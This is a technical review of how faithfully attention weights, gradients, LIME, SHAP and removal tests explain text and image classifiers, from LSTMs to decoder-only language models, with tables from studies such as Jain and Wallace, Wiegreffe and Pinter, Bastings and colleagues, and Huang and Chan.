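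On the LSTMs of 2019, splitting relevance equally between gate and signal had been no better than deleting words at random. The difference may come from where the two are multiplied. Mamba's output gate acts once per layer, so an equal split there does not halve the relevance again at every time step. In the recurrence, where an equal split would do so, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues still treat the gate-like factors as constants and assign all the relevance to the signal.

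## Attention weights as explanations in recurrent text classifiers

Many recurrent text classifiers have an attention layer on top of the LSTM. The layer gives every position in the text a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1, so they look like an attribution obtained without extra computation. Researchers often displayed them as heatmaps and treated the words with the highest weights as the reasons for the output. In 2019, two papers with opposing titles tested this interpretation and started a dispute that later work extended to transformers.

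### What the weights multiply

The usual encoder is a bidirectional LSTM, a pair of LSTMs that process the text in opposite directions. Their two states at position t together form the hidden state hₜ. The attention layer scores each hidden state, turns the scores into weights and averages the states:

eₜ = v · tanh(W hₜ)

αₜ = exp(eₜ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

p = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ)

Here W, v and θ are learned parameters, αₜ is the attention weight, and σ turns the final score into a probability p. If the task includes a second text, such as a question, eₜ also depends on it.

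An attention weight applies to a hidden state, not to a word. In "a dreadful film", the forward LSTM carries information about "dreadful" into the state at "film", and the backward LSTM carries it into the state at "a". A high weight on "film" could therefore mean that the classifier is using "dreadful".

This also limits how much the weights can matter. The final score equals Σ αₜsₜ, where sₜ = θ · hₜ is the score position t would produce alone. Suppose the hidden states of a negative review all encode its negative tone, so that their scores range from −4.8 to −4.4. Any set of weights then gives a final score in that range, and a probability of a positive review between 0.008 and 0.012. The prediction would hardly change if all the weight moved from "dreadful" to "the".

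### Correlations and alternative weights

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested this on ten English datasets covering sentiment, news topics, drug reactions, hospital notes, question answering and sentence pairs.

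They compared attention with the size of gradient times input, computed with the attention weights held fixed, and with leave-one-out, a form of occlusion that deletes one word at a time. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.44 means the rankings agree on 72 percent of pairs.

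Besides the LSTM, they tested a convolutional encoder and a simple "averaging" encoder, in which each hidden state depends only on the word at its position. The table gives the mean τ between attention and each measure. Where two figures appear, there is one for each class.

| Dataset | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, leave-one-out | Averaging, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 0.44, 0.43 | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.67, 0.68 |
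| 20 Newsgroups, baseball or hockey | 0.07, 0.21 | 0.06, 0.20 | 0.79, 0.75 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes or not | 0.42, 0.40 | 0.41, 0.45 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| bAbI, questions that need two facts | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.68 |

The formula predicts this gap between the encoders. In the averaging model, word t affects the output only through hₜ, so its gradient contains αₜ as a factor. In the LSTM, a word affects many hidden states, and its gradient sums its effects through all of them.

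One objection is that most words in a text matter little, so their order is mostly noise, and noise lowers τ. Jain and Wallace reply that noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. Yet those two agreed with each other more than either did with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. (SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, was an exception.)

They then changed the weights directly, leaving the hidden states unchanged. In one negative film review, the attention heatmap highlights "waste". Shuffling the weights at random 100 times changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. For this review, they found a set that highlights "was" instead of "waste" and gives the same output.

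Jain and Wallace measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that fall on entirely different words. Their search often came close to this maximum, but it was much less successful for patients whom the model classified as diabetic. They suggest that a few words in those patients' notes, such as the name of the disease, are decisive. The length of the notes, 1,858 tokens on average, may also contribute, since a hidden state far from a decisive word may contain little trace of it.

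Jain and Wallace state flatly in their abstract that standard attention modules do not provide meaningful explanations. But in the body of the paper they limit their main findings to recurrent encoders, a restriction largely missing from their preprint, and concede that the trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights.

### Idle attention and trained adversaries

That concession is central to Wiegreffe and Pinter's (2019) reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*. An attention layer computes its weights from the hidden states, using parameters trained alongside the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace's search detached the weights from this computation and chose new ones separately for each text, so it never produced a working model that assigns those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that an explanation isn't false just because another one exists. An average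 IMDb review has 179 tokens and the classifier outputs a single number, which means that many different sets of weights will give the same result.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the classifiers needed attention. They retrained each LSTM with equal weights on all positions and compared F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. F1 fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, a set of news articles, and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. The loss was larger on IMDb (0.902 to 0.879) and on the diabetes notes (0.775 to 0.706). They dropped AG News and 20 Newsgroups, arguing that if a model doesn't need attention, changing the weights proves nothing about whether attention explains its predictions.

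This weakens one of Jain and Wallace's most striking results, since 20 Newsgroups had some of their lowest correlations. It does not explain the moderate correlations on IMDb and the diabetes notes, where attention did help. It is also no use to a developer who wants to explain a news classifier, because the heatmap will look just as convincing when attention doesn't help the classifier.

The equal-weights test is also limited, because a network trained without useful attention may learn to solve the task differently. Equal accuracy shows that the task can be done without attention, but not that the original network didn't use it.

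Wiegreffe and Pinter wanted to find alternative attention weights that a real model would produce. They trained adversaries, which were complete LSTMs, to match the original model's predictions while attending to different positions. On IMDb, one adversary had an F1 of 0.906, and its weights diverged from the original weights by 0.405 on average. The divergence was 0.043 for a model trained only to match the predictions. A coherent model can therefore produce weights that differ greatly from the original ones, though for a given change in the predictions, the differences were smaller than in Jain and Wallace's search.

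Judging the size of a divergence also requires a baseline, because two ordinary training runs can produce different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained their classifiers from eight random starting points. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, but varied considerably for patients without diabetes. The large divergences that Jain and Wallace found for those patients are therefore less impressive.

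In a further test, a small network processed each word without context and combined the results using fixed weights from another source. If attention weights identify informative words, they should help this network. The table gives the network's F1.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The small network's own training | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
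| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary LSTM's weights were better than those the small network learned itself. On SST and IMDb, the adversary's weights were worse than equal weights. Anaemia is an outlier, perhaps because the adversary stayed closer to the original there.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention learns something meaningful about the words during ordinary training. This seems right, but their test measures which words are informative in the data, not which words the LSTM used. The IMDb adversary in this test classified reviews with an F1 of 0.905, even though its weights were a poor guide to which words were informative. Its hidden states presumably contained information from elsewhere in the review. An accurate LSTM can therefore produce a heatmap that highlights uninformative words.

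For LSTM classifiers, the two papers are closer than their titles suggest. Ordinary attention weights are not arbitrary, but a high weight does not show that a word was responsible for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that the adversaries should concern anyone who wants one true, faithful explanation from attention. They consider attention easier to defend as a plausible explanation than as a faithful one.

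The formula for the final score also suggests a better way to use the weights. Position t contributes αₜsₜ, so even a large weight adds almost nothing if sₜ is close to zero. The gradient of the final score with respect to αₜ is sₜ, so multiplying the weight by its gradient gives the whole contribution. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes a test in which Serrano and Smith deleted tokens and measured how soon the decision changed. Rankings that combined attention with its gradient did better than rankings based on attention alone. The combined score still applies to a hidden state rather than to a single word.

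### Agreement between methods as a test

Wiegreffe and Pinter found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing, but Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, questioned whether such correlations can test an explanation. They compared attention with five attribution methods on two sentiment datasets and three sentence-pair datasets, using a bidirectional LSTM and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

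The methods were LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input and passes the differences back to the input. The two SHAP approximations are Grad-SHAP, which builds on integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT.

DistilBERT has attention in every layer, so the researchers used attention rollout to get one score per token. As Sarpong and Commey describe, rollout first averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix to account for information that stays at its own position. It then multiplies the resulting matrices together. The table gives the mean τ for several pairs of methods.

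| Pair of methods | LSTM, IMDb | LSTM, SNLI | DistilBERT, IMDb | DistilBERT, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

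With the LSTM on IMDb, attention agrees least with the other explanation methods. On SNLI, it agrees with DeepLIFT slightly better than integrated gradients does. On DistilBERT, hardly any methods agree unless one builds on the other, so low agreement there is no more reason to reject attention than to reject the other methods.

Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP approximate the same quantity, so when their rankings have almost nothing in common, at least one of them must be a poor approximation. Low agreement doesn't show which one, and both may be poor. High agreement doesn't prove that methods are accurate, because similar methods can share the same errors. Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP, which perform nearly the same calculation, had a τ of 0.94 for the LSTM on IMDb.

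Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong. If a review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", leave-one-out may give both words low scores because they are redundant, while attention gives both high weights because the network uses both positions. Neely and colleagues show that τ can be low even when explanations look alike. For one SST sentence, almost all the methods highlighted "technically", but their average τ was 0.01 because the methods ranked the other words differently.

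Finding out which method is wrong requires outside information, such as the known answers in the tests on recurrent networks. Those tests cast some doubt on the methods Jain and Wallace compared attention with. With an LSTM, gradient times input and one-word occlusion did much worse than the best methods on the spliced 20 Newsgroups documents of Poerner and colleagues. That task had 20 topics instead of two, but the result suggests that attention may not be the only reason for the low correlations on this dataset.

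Neely and colleagues recommend trying several explanation methods and having people check whether the explanations match their intuition about the task. Such checks are a reasonable way to judge plausibility, but they do not replace the missing test of faithfulness.

### What carries over to transformers

A transformer relies on attention to move information between tokens, whereas an LSTM has already mixed information across words before its attention layer acts. Neely and colleagues' equal-weights test shows this difference on MNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs, where equal weights reduced DistilBERT's accuracy from 77.9 to 59.9 percent but the LSTM's only from 66.7 to 65.9. The effect also depends on the dataset, since on IMDb DistilBERT lost just 1.1 points and the LSTM lost nothing. Wiegreffe and Pinter had found a small benefit from attention on the same reviews, so whether attention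 improves accuracy can depend on the details of the experiment.

The 2019 experiments therefore could not settle whether attention explains transformers. The fact that transformers need attention doesn't settle the question either, because a necessary component can still be a poor guide to which words mattered. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased the attention that language models paid to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24 percent. Performance did not change on GPT-2 or the smaller of two LLaMA models, and there were signs of harm on the larger one. The researchers conclude that these tokens matter because of what is computed in their hidden states, not how much attention they receive. The evidence is limited, since they verified the increase only at a distance of five tokens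 and tested a modest change to broad classes of words.

There are theoretical arguments against both attention weights and explanation methods applied after training. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* analyses a simple attention-based model mathematically and finds that these methods can capture more useful information than the weights. *Attention Mechanisms Don’t Learn Additive Models* proves that transformers cannot represent the linear or additive models that many of these methods use as approximations.

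In the most direct recent comparison, *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested attention and gradient attributions on seven language models. They kept the 20 percent of tokens that each method ranked highest and measured how often these preserved the prediction better than random sets of the same size. A method no better than chance would do so 50 percent of the time.

Whether attention or gradients did better depended on the model. On e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations, attention won 64.0 percent of comparisons for GPT-2 and gradients won 29.5 percent. For Llama 3.1, gradients did better, with 97.2 percent against 85.2 percent for attention. These figures are for a test that deleted the remaining tokens.

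The results also depended on how the researchers removed tokens. For Llama 3.2 on the same dataset, attention won 86.4 percent of comparisons when they deleted the other tokens, but only 42.6 percent, worse than choosing words at random, when they replaced those tokens with text from other examples. Gradients stayed at about 83 percent under both procedures, so testing with deletion alone would have made attention look slightly better than gradients for this model.

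## Text classifiers compared across tasks and architectures

In Basu and Chakraborty's tests, attention did better than gradients on one language model and worse on another. To learn how common such reversals are, researchers have to vary the task, the architecture and the explanation method in one experiment. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to do this, when most studies varied at most two of the three.

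### Three tasks and three architectures

The classifiers were a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT, trained on three English datasets in which people had marked the words that support each label. In e-SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. An average pair has 27 tokens, of which annotators marked about 5. Texts in Movie Reviews average 835 tokens, with 56 marked. In Tweet Sentiment Extraction, annotators marked about half of the 20 tokens in a typical tweet.

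The study compared six explanation methods: the gradient, gradient times input, occlusion, LIME, a sampling version of SHAP, and guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network. The three gradient methods produce one number for every entry of a word's vector. Atanasova and colleagues combined these numbers either by averaging them or by taking the length of the resulting vector, which ignores signs. They scored each version on five properties:

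- Human agreement: how highly the explanation ranks the words that annotators marked.
- Faithfulness: how quickly the network's F1 falls as the researchers mask 10, 20, 30 percent of the words and so on, starting with the highest-ranked. The score is the area under this curve, so lower is better.
- Confidence indication: how accurately a simple regression can predict the network's confidence from the attribution scores.
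- Rationale consistency: whether two networks with similar internal activations for a text also receive similar explanations for it.
- Dataset consistency: the same comparison for two texts and one network.

The two consistency measures improve on ordinary stability tests, because they ask for similar explanations only where the network's internal activations are similar.

When the researchers scaled the scores for the five properties to a common range and averaged them, a gradient method ranked first or second in all nine combinations of task and architecture. But the average can be misleading. For the convolutional network on tweets, LIME had the highest average but the worst faithfulness score. The table gives the faithfulness scores for two of the datasets.

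| Method | Tweets, BERT | Tweets, conv. | Tweets, LSTM | Reviews, BERT | Reviews, conv. | Reviews, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 39.3 | 35.7 | 37.2 | 49.1 | 49.0 | 36.2 |
| Gradient times input, length | 37.0 | 35.9 | 36.8 | 50.2 | 49.2 | 36.0 |
| Gradient times input, average | 55.5 | 64.5 | 48.7 | 64.5 | 62.1 | 43.6 |
| Occlusion | 52.2 | 61.2 | 48.7 | 69.0 | 59.9 | 45.0 |
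| LIME | 42.2 | 65.8 | 55.0 | 59.0 | 59.1 | 44.4 |
| SHAP, sampled | 53.0 | 64.7 | 54.0 | 65.8 | 59.7 | 44.1 |

A gradient method that used the vector's length had the best faithfulness score in all nine combinations of task and architecture. These methods also need little computation. For BERT on e-SNLI, sampled SHAP needed about 330 times as many operations as the gradient.

On film reviews, the best methods for BERT and the convolutional network were no better than a random ranking, which scored 49.3 there and 56.5 on tweets. On tweets, LIME was not far behind the best methods for BERT but came last for the convolutional network. LIME, occlusion and sampled SHAP were the best at indicating confidence, which is unsurprising because they work by measuring changes in the output. No method had the best rationale consistency for every architecture and task, although occlusion did for the LSTM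 on all three tasks.

### Comparing scores between networks

Atanasova and colleagues also compared architectures and found that seven of nine methods had their best faithfulness scores on the convolutional network. They suggested that simpler networks may be easier to explain, but this conclusion is much less secure than the ranking of methods within one network. On film reviews, for example, the LSTM's F1 was only 0.57 before any masking, compared with 0.86 for BERT, so the area under its F1 curve, and hence its faithfulness score, was bound to be low.

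Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that the problem arises even when two models start from the same output. Consider two linear models with four features, all equal to 1:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

f₁ and f₂ both output 1, and the correct attributions are their coefficients. Removing the features of f₁ from the largest coefficient to the smallest lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 after each step, which gives an average comprehensiveness of 0.75. For f₂ the total falls are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, with an average of 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the one for f₂ scores higher because f₂ relies mainly on one feature.

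Edin and colleagues found that the highest score any ranking could reach on short Yelp reviews was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model (a variant of BERT) and 0.8 for one BERT model. When they rescaled the scores of twelve transformer classifiers by the best and worst achievable values, the order of the models often changed, but the order of the explanation methods within each model mostly stayed the same. Atanasova and colleagues measured F1 instead of the model's output, but their scores are also hard to compare across architectures.

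### Words that people mark

On e-SNLI, the best method for BERT scored 0.62 for human agreement, compared with 0.51 for the best method for the LSTM and 0.30 for a random ranking. On tweets, the convolutional network scored higher than BERT, at 0.82 to 0.77. Atanasova and colleagues' own figures therefore contradict their statement that agreement was always lower for the other two architectures than for BERT, a pattern that would suggest better models reason more like people.

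The results for untrained networks, which the researchers included as a check, show a more serious problem. On film reviews, gradient length scored 0.108 for the trained LSTM and 0.106 for an LSTM with random weights, while a random ranking scored 0.079. The untrained LSTM had learned nothing about films, so its above-chance agreement must come from something other than reasons for a decision, perhaps word position or the size of the word vectors.

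A trained network may use different words from the ones people mark. Suppose a review ends, "The plot drags and the jokes are stale. 3 out of 10," and annotators mark "drags" and "stale". *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that BERT classifiers trained on IMDb reviews largely ignore the rest of a review that contains a rating like this. A faithful explanation would then highlight "3 out of 10" and have no overlap with the marked words, while an unfaithful one that highlighted "stale" would score well against the annotations.

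In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, a follow-up to the 2020 study, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) found signs of this conflict. They compared explanations made of single words with those made of linked words or phrases, removing the same number of tokens for each. Single-word explanations had the best comprehensiveness in 7 of 12 comparisons, but they often agreed with annotators less than random selections did. Phrases agreed better with annotators but had lower comprehensiveness. The best method again depended on the architecture. For single words, attention gave the highest comprehensiveness on BERT, and SHAP did on BART, a transformer with a separate decoder for producing text.

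### Planting a cue in real text

If researchers can't find out which words a classifier uses, they can try to control which words it uses. The spliced documents of Poerner and colleagues did this only approximately. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, control this much more tightly by changing both the text and the labels. One of their experiments uses beer reviews. An invented review with a positive label illustrates the steps: "The beer pours a deep amber with an earthy smell and a clean finish."

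1. Replace the label with the result of a coin toss, in this case negative. After this has happened to every review, the original words carry no information about the labels, and no classifier can expect more than 50 percent accuracy from them.
2. Plant a cue that matches the new label. In positive reviews, every article becomes "the". In negative reviews, every article becomes "a". The example now reads, "A beer pours a deep amber with a earthy smell and a clean finish."
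3. Train a classifier and check its accuracy on new reviews. Zhou and colleagues' classifiers were correct more than 97 percent of the time on 1,000 test reviews. A classifier that ignored the articles would have practically no chance of doing this.
4. List every place where the cue could occur under either label. Here these are the four articles. The step matters most when only one class receives a cue, because the classifier can then treat its absence as evidence for the other class.
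5. Explain the classifier's output and add up the share of the attribution that falls on those places. It should be close to 100 percent. In the example, an explanation that gave all 14 words the same score would put 29 percent on the articles.

The coin toss is necessary because a classifier could otherwise recognise good reviews from words like "delicious" and ignore the articles. In the general version, each review keeps its label with probability r, and a classifier that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of r and 1 − r. With r = 0.8, for example, accuracy reliably above 80 percent shows that the classifier uses the cue.

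Attention failed this test. Zhou and colleagues used an LSTM with an attention layer, similar to Wiegreffe and Pinter's. Over 11 training runs, articles received an average of 10.3 percent of the attention, compared with their 7.9 percent share of the words, even though they were the only useful words. One likely reason is that attention weights apply to hidden states, not to words.

In a harder version, only the articles in the first half of a review matched the label, while those in the second half were all "a" or all "the" at random. The informative articles received 15.9 percent of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points between runs. In one run they received nearly all the attention, which would have looked like a clear success on its own. When the two halves were swapped, informative articles received 12.0 percent and uninformative ones about 12.6 percent.

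Rationale models did better. In these models, a selector picks out some of the words and a classifier sees only those words. On the simple version, they chose articles almost perfectly, except for one model that tended to pick the first few words of each review. On the harder version, they still chose almost only articles, but they included uninformative ones and missed some informative ones. These errors were worse in models that used reinforcement learning to train the selector. The classifier needs only one informative article, so training does little to make the selector choose its other words well. The selected words always include the ones the classifier used, but a reader can't tell which those were.

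Zhou and colleagues tested the other methods, including gradients, LIME and SHAP, only on images. They planted cues such as blurring or a watermark in photographs of birds. SHAP did best, but on average it put only 69 percent of the attribution on the altered areas, which covered 40 percent of the image. Most methods were better at highlighting a watermark than at indicating its absence, so they explained one class better than the other.

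### Cues of one or two tokens

Randomising the labels makes the test clean but also leaves the classifier with only one thing to learn. Bastings and colleagues kept the original task. They took a real dataset and added 20 percent more examples, each made by inserting special tokens into a real text and setting the label by a rule. They used three rules:

- Single token: "#0" means one class and "#1" the other.
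- Token in context: "#0" and "#1" have these meanings only if a third special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the class.

For the second and third rules, they also added single special tokens to some ordinary examples without changing the label, so that one token alone would not be enough to determine it.

They then checked that the models had learned the rules. On test sets in which every text contained a planted cue, all of these models were at least 99.7 percent accurate, while models trained on the original data were right half the time. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by at most 0.6 points on average.

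The experiment covered an LSTM and BERT on three datasets: SST-2 (short sentences from film reviews), IMDb (much longer film reviews), and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic. The table shows the results for IMDb. The score is the share of planted tokens that an explanation ranked first, or in the first two places when a pair was planted.

| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered |
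|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 1.00 | .50 | .52 | .99 | .87 | .96 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | .35 | .81 | .59 | .35 | .50 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | .71 | .79 | .99 | .62 | .61 |
| LIME | 1.00 | .66 | .80 | .99 | .77 | .71 |

For ordered pairs, the best method on the LSTM is the worst on BERT, and vice versa. The rank correlation between the two architectures is −0.8, but this figure is less precise than it looks, because the top three methods on the LSTM are within 0.02 of each other and Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once. Still, the reversal is large and appears on all three datasets. The researchers suggest that BERT's gradients may be less noisy because its layers have direct connections that skip over part of the computation.

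Scores also depended on the dataset. With the LSTM and a single planted token, the length of the gradient scored .95 on SST-2 and 1.00 on IMDb but only .37 on the toxic comments.

The details of a method can matter as much as the choice of method. For BERT and ordered pairs on SST-2, integrated gradients scored .71 with mask tokens as the baseline, .31 with zeros and .14 with padding tokens. Averaging the entries of BERT's gradient instead of taking its length reduced the scores from nearly 1 to about .4. The claim that integrated gradients works on BERT is therefore too vague to assess unless it specifies the baseline.

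For BERT, these results agree with those of Atanasova and colleagues, who also found that the length of the gradient was a good choice and that averaging could do badly. For the LSTM, they conflict: in the 2020 removal tests, the length of the gradient was clearly better than gradient times input with averaging on all three tasks, but with planted cues, gradient times input was at least as good in eight of nine cases. (Bastings and colleagues added up the entries instead of averaging them, but this ranks the words the same way.) Gradient times input had also been much better on the spliced newsgroup posts of Poerner and colleagues.

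Nobody has established why these results conflict. The networks and tasks differed, and masking gives a network unfamiliar text, whereas the planted tokens had appeared in the training data. The planted cues are better evidence about what the LSTM was doing, because they come with a check that the model uses them.

### From planted words to subtler cues

Success at finding a single planted word is weak evidence that a method will handle harder cases. All four methods scored 1.00 on the LSTM for a single token in IMDb reviews, so that test could not distinguish between them. On the same dataset and architecture, their scores for a token in context ranged from .35 to .71, even though that cue was not subtle. A score near .50 for a pair may mean that the explanation ranks one token first and the other far down. On the toxic comments, a reader would have had to go through an average of 26 words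 of the gradient's ranking to find both tokens of a cue in context.

Real cues can be harder in other ways. The planted tokens determined the label completely, whereas a word in ordinary text may only make a label slightly more likely, and dozens of such words can contribute to one decision. A classifier might also respond to cues that aren't words, such as sentence length or the number of words two sentences share, and a heatmap has no obvious way of showing these. Bastings and colleagues chose word-based cues partly for this reason.

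A developer who saw "#0" highlighted in a film review would immediately suspect an error in the data, but highlights on "a" and "the" would look like noise, even if they were the whole explanation, as they were in the beer reviews.

Failure is more informative than success, because if an explanation method can't find a cue that determines the label and that the model certainly uses, there is little reason to trust it to find a weaker one with the same settings and model. Zhou and colleagues recommend that before explaining the real model, developers train one that must use a known feature and check that the planned method finds it. This trial is most useful if the planted feature resembles the one the developers are worried about. If they suspect that the model relies on ratings, for example, the planted feature would be a phrase of several words rather than a single new token.

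### Removal tests for models that generate text

Most large language models today are decoder-only transformers, which predict each token from the ones before it. Training one from scratch to plant a cue takes a lot of computation, so researchers mostly use removal tests on the finished model. Zhao and Shan (2024) proposed two popular scores, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, which are soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. They treat each attribution score as a probability instead of removing a fixed number of top words. For sufficiency, a word with a score of 0.8 has an 80 percent chance of staying in the input, and otherwise its vector is replaced with zeros. A good result is an output close to the original. For comprehensiveness, the same word has an 80 percent chance of being removed, and a good result is a large change in the output.

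Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out a flaw in this procedure. An explanation with higher scores overall keeps more words in the sufficiency test, and an output computed from more words tends to be closer to the original, whichever words they are. Suppose two methods explain the output for "a dreadful little film":

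| Word | Method A | Method B | Method A, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| dreadful | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| little | 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| film | 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Average number of words kept | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Method A identifies the important word much more clearly, but Method B keeps 60 percent more text. Huang and Chan control for this difference by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that their average reaches a fixed target. For a target of 0.4, they take the square root of Method A's scores (power ½) and leave Method B's unchanged. Both methods then keep 1.6 words on average, but Method A keeps "dreadful" 90 percent of the time and Method B only half the time. They repeat this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and compute the area under the resulting curve.

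The control changed the comparison a great deal. The table gives the sufficiency scores for Llama 3.1 on IMDb reviews; higher scores are better. The two sets of scores are on different scales, so only the order of the methods can be compared. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention. Value Zeroing measures the effect of setting part of a token's internal representation to zero.

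| Method | Original score | Words kept | Controlled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.138 | 62 | 0.590 |
| Random scores | 0.132 | 80 | 0.551 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.089 | 18 | 0.585 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.087 | 20 | 0.574 |
| Gradient | 0.087 | 21 | 0.568 |
| Gradient times input | 0.086 | 19 | 0.570 |
| Attention | 0.052 | 17 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.032 | 8 | 0.592 |

In the original test, random scores did better than every established method because they kept the most words. With the control, random scores came last, and the two methods that had ranked lowest moved to the top.

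With the control, no method was consistently best on sufficiency across five datasets and two models. Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness for both Llama and Mistral, but its lead on Llama depends on one dataset, BoolQ, where scores are several times larger than elsewhere. Averaged over the other four datasets, Value Zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT are ahead of it. Huang and Chan also gave Grad-ELLM an advantage by choosing the number of layers it uses separately for each dataset and model, based on the same scores they report. Random scores had a higher average comprehensiveness than attention on Llama and than gradient times input on Mistral.

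The control also leaves the problem of unfamiliar inputs in place, as Huang and Chan acknowledge.

Results that use the original scores need some caution. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) used these scores to compare a new attribution method with older ones. The new method also came first on five other removal measures, so its advantage does not depend on the original scores alone. Small samples are another weakness of this literature. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) covers six language models but reports its faithfulness measures for only seven prompts.

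A generative model can also supply removed information from memory, which limits what comprehensiveness can measure. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports this problem for Wikipedia biographies. If the prompt loses the sentence that gives a scientist's field, a model that has memorized facts about the scientist may still name the field correctly. The removed sentence then looks unimportant, even if the model used it when it was present.

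Finally, each generated token becomes an input for the next one, so it is not obvious which tokens an explanation should cover. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied integrated gradients to a language model's answers to 120 questions. The model's own earlier words received 29 percent of the attribution and the question received 25 percent. These figures are a reasonable account of what helped the model predict the next token, but they do not show that the question mattered less for the answer as a whole.

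A removal test has to match the question the explanation is meant to answer. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", and the explanation is about which English words led to "noir". According to Nguyen, the test should remove only English words, leave "Le chien est" in place, and measure how the probability of "noir" changes. If the model wrote a new translation after each removal, the test would no longer measure the effect of the English words on "noir" with the preceding French words held fixed.

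## Image classifiers compared across datasets and convolutional networks

Many of the attribution methods in the text studies were first developed for images, and the early tests on images were narrow. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists the datasets and networks used in 15 earlier papers, including those that introduced eight well-known methods. Thirteen tested one or two networks, and none tested more than three. Five tested a single network on a single dataset, always ImageNet. Only three of the 15 examined whether results were consistent.

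Duan and colleagues compared the eight methods in many more settings and found that their ranking often changed. The rankings come from removal tests, which have faults of their own, so interpreting this result requires understanding how those tests work.

### Removing the most or the least relevant pixels first

A removal test on images can remove the pixels that an attribution ranks as most relevant first (MoRF) or those it ranks as least relevant first (LeRF). If the attribution is good, accuracy should fall quickly under MoRF and stay high for as long as possible under LeRF. MoRF mainly tests the top of the ranking and LeRF the bottom, so some disagreement between their results is natural.

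Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, scored eight methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, filling the removed pixels with a constant colour. They found almost no correlation (−0.01) between the rankings from removing the most important pixels first and those from removing the least important first. Among four versions of integrated gradients, the one that averages over noisy copies of the image came last in one order and first in the other.

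### ROAR: retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues designed their retraining test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), to correct for unfamiliar inputs. They showed how serious that problem can be with a small dataset of 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They ranked the features in exactly the wrong order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the useless features were removed, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75 percent of the features were gone and the first useful one was removed.

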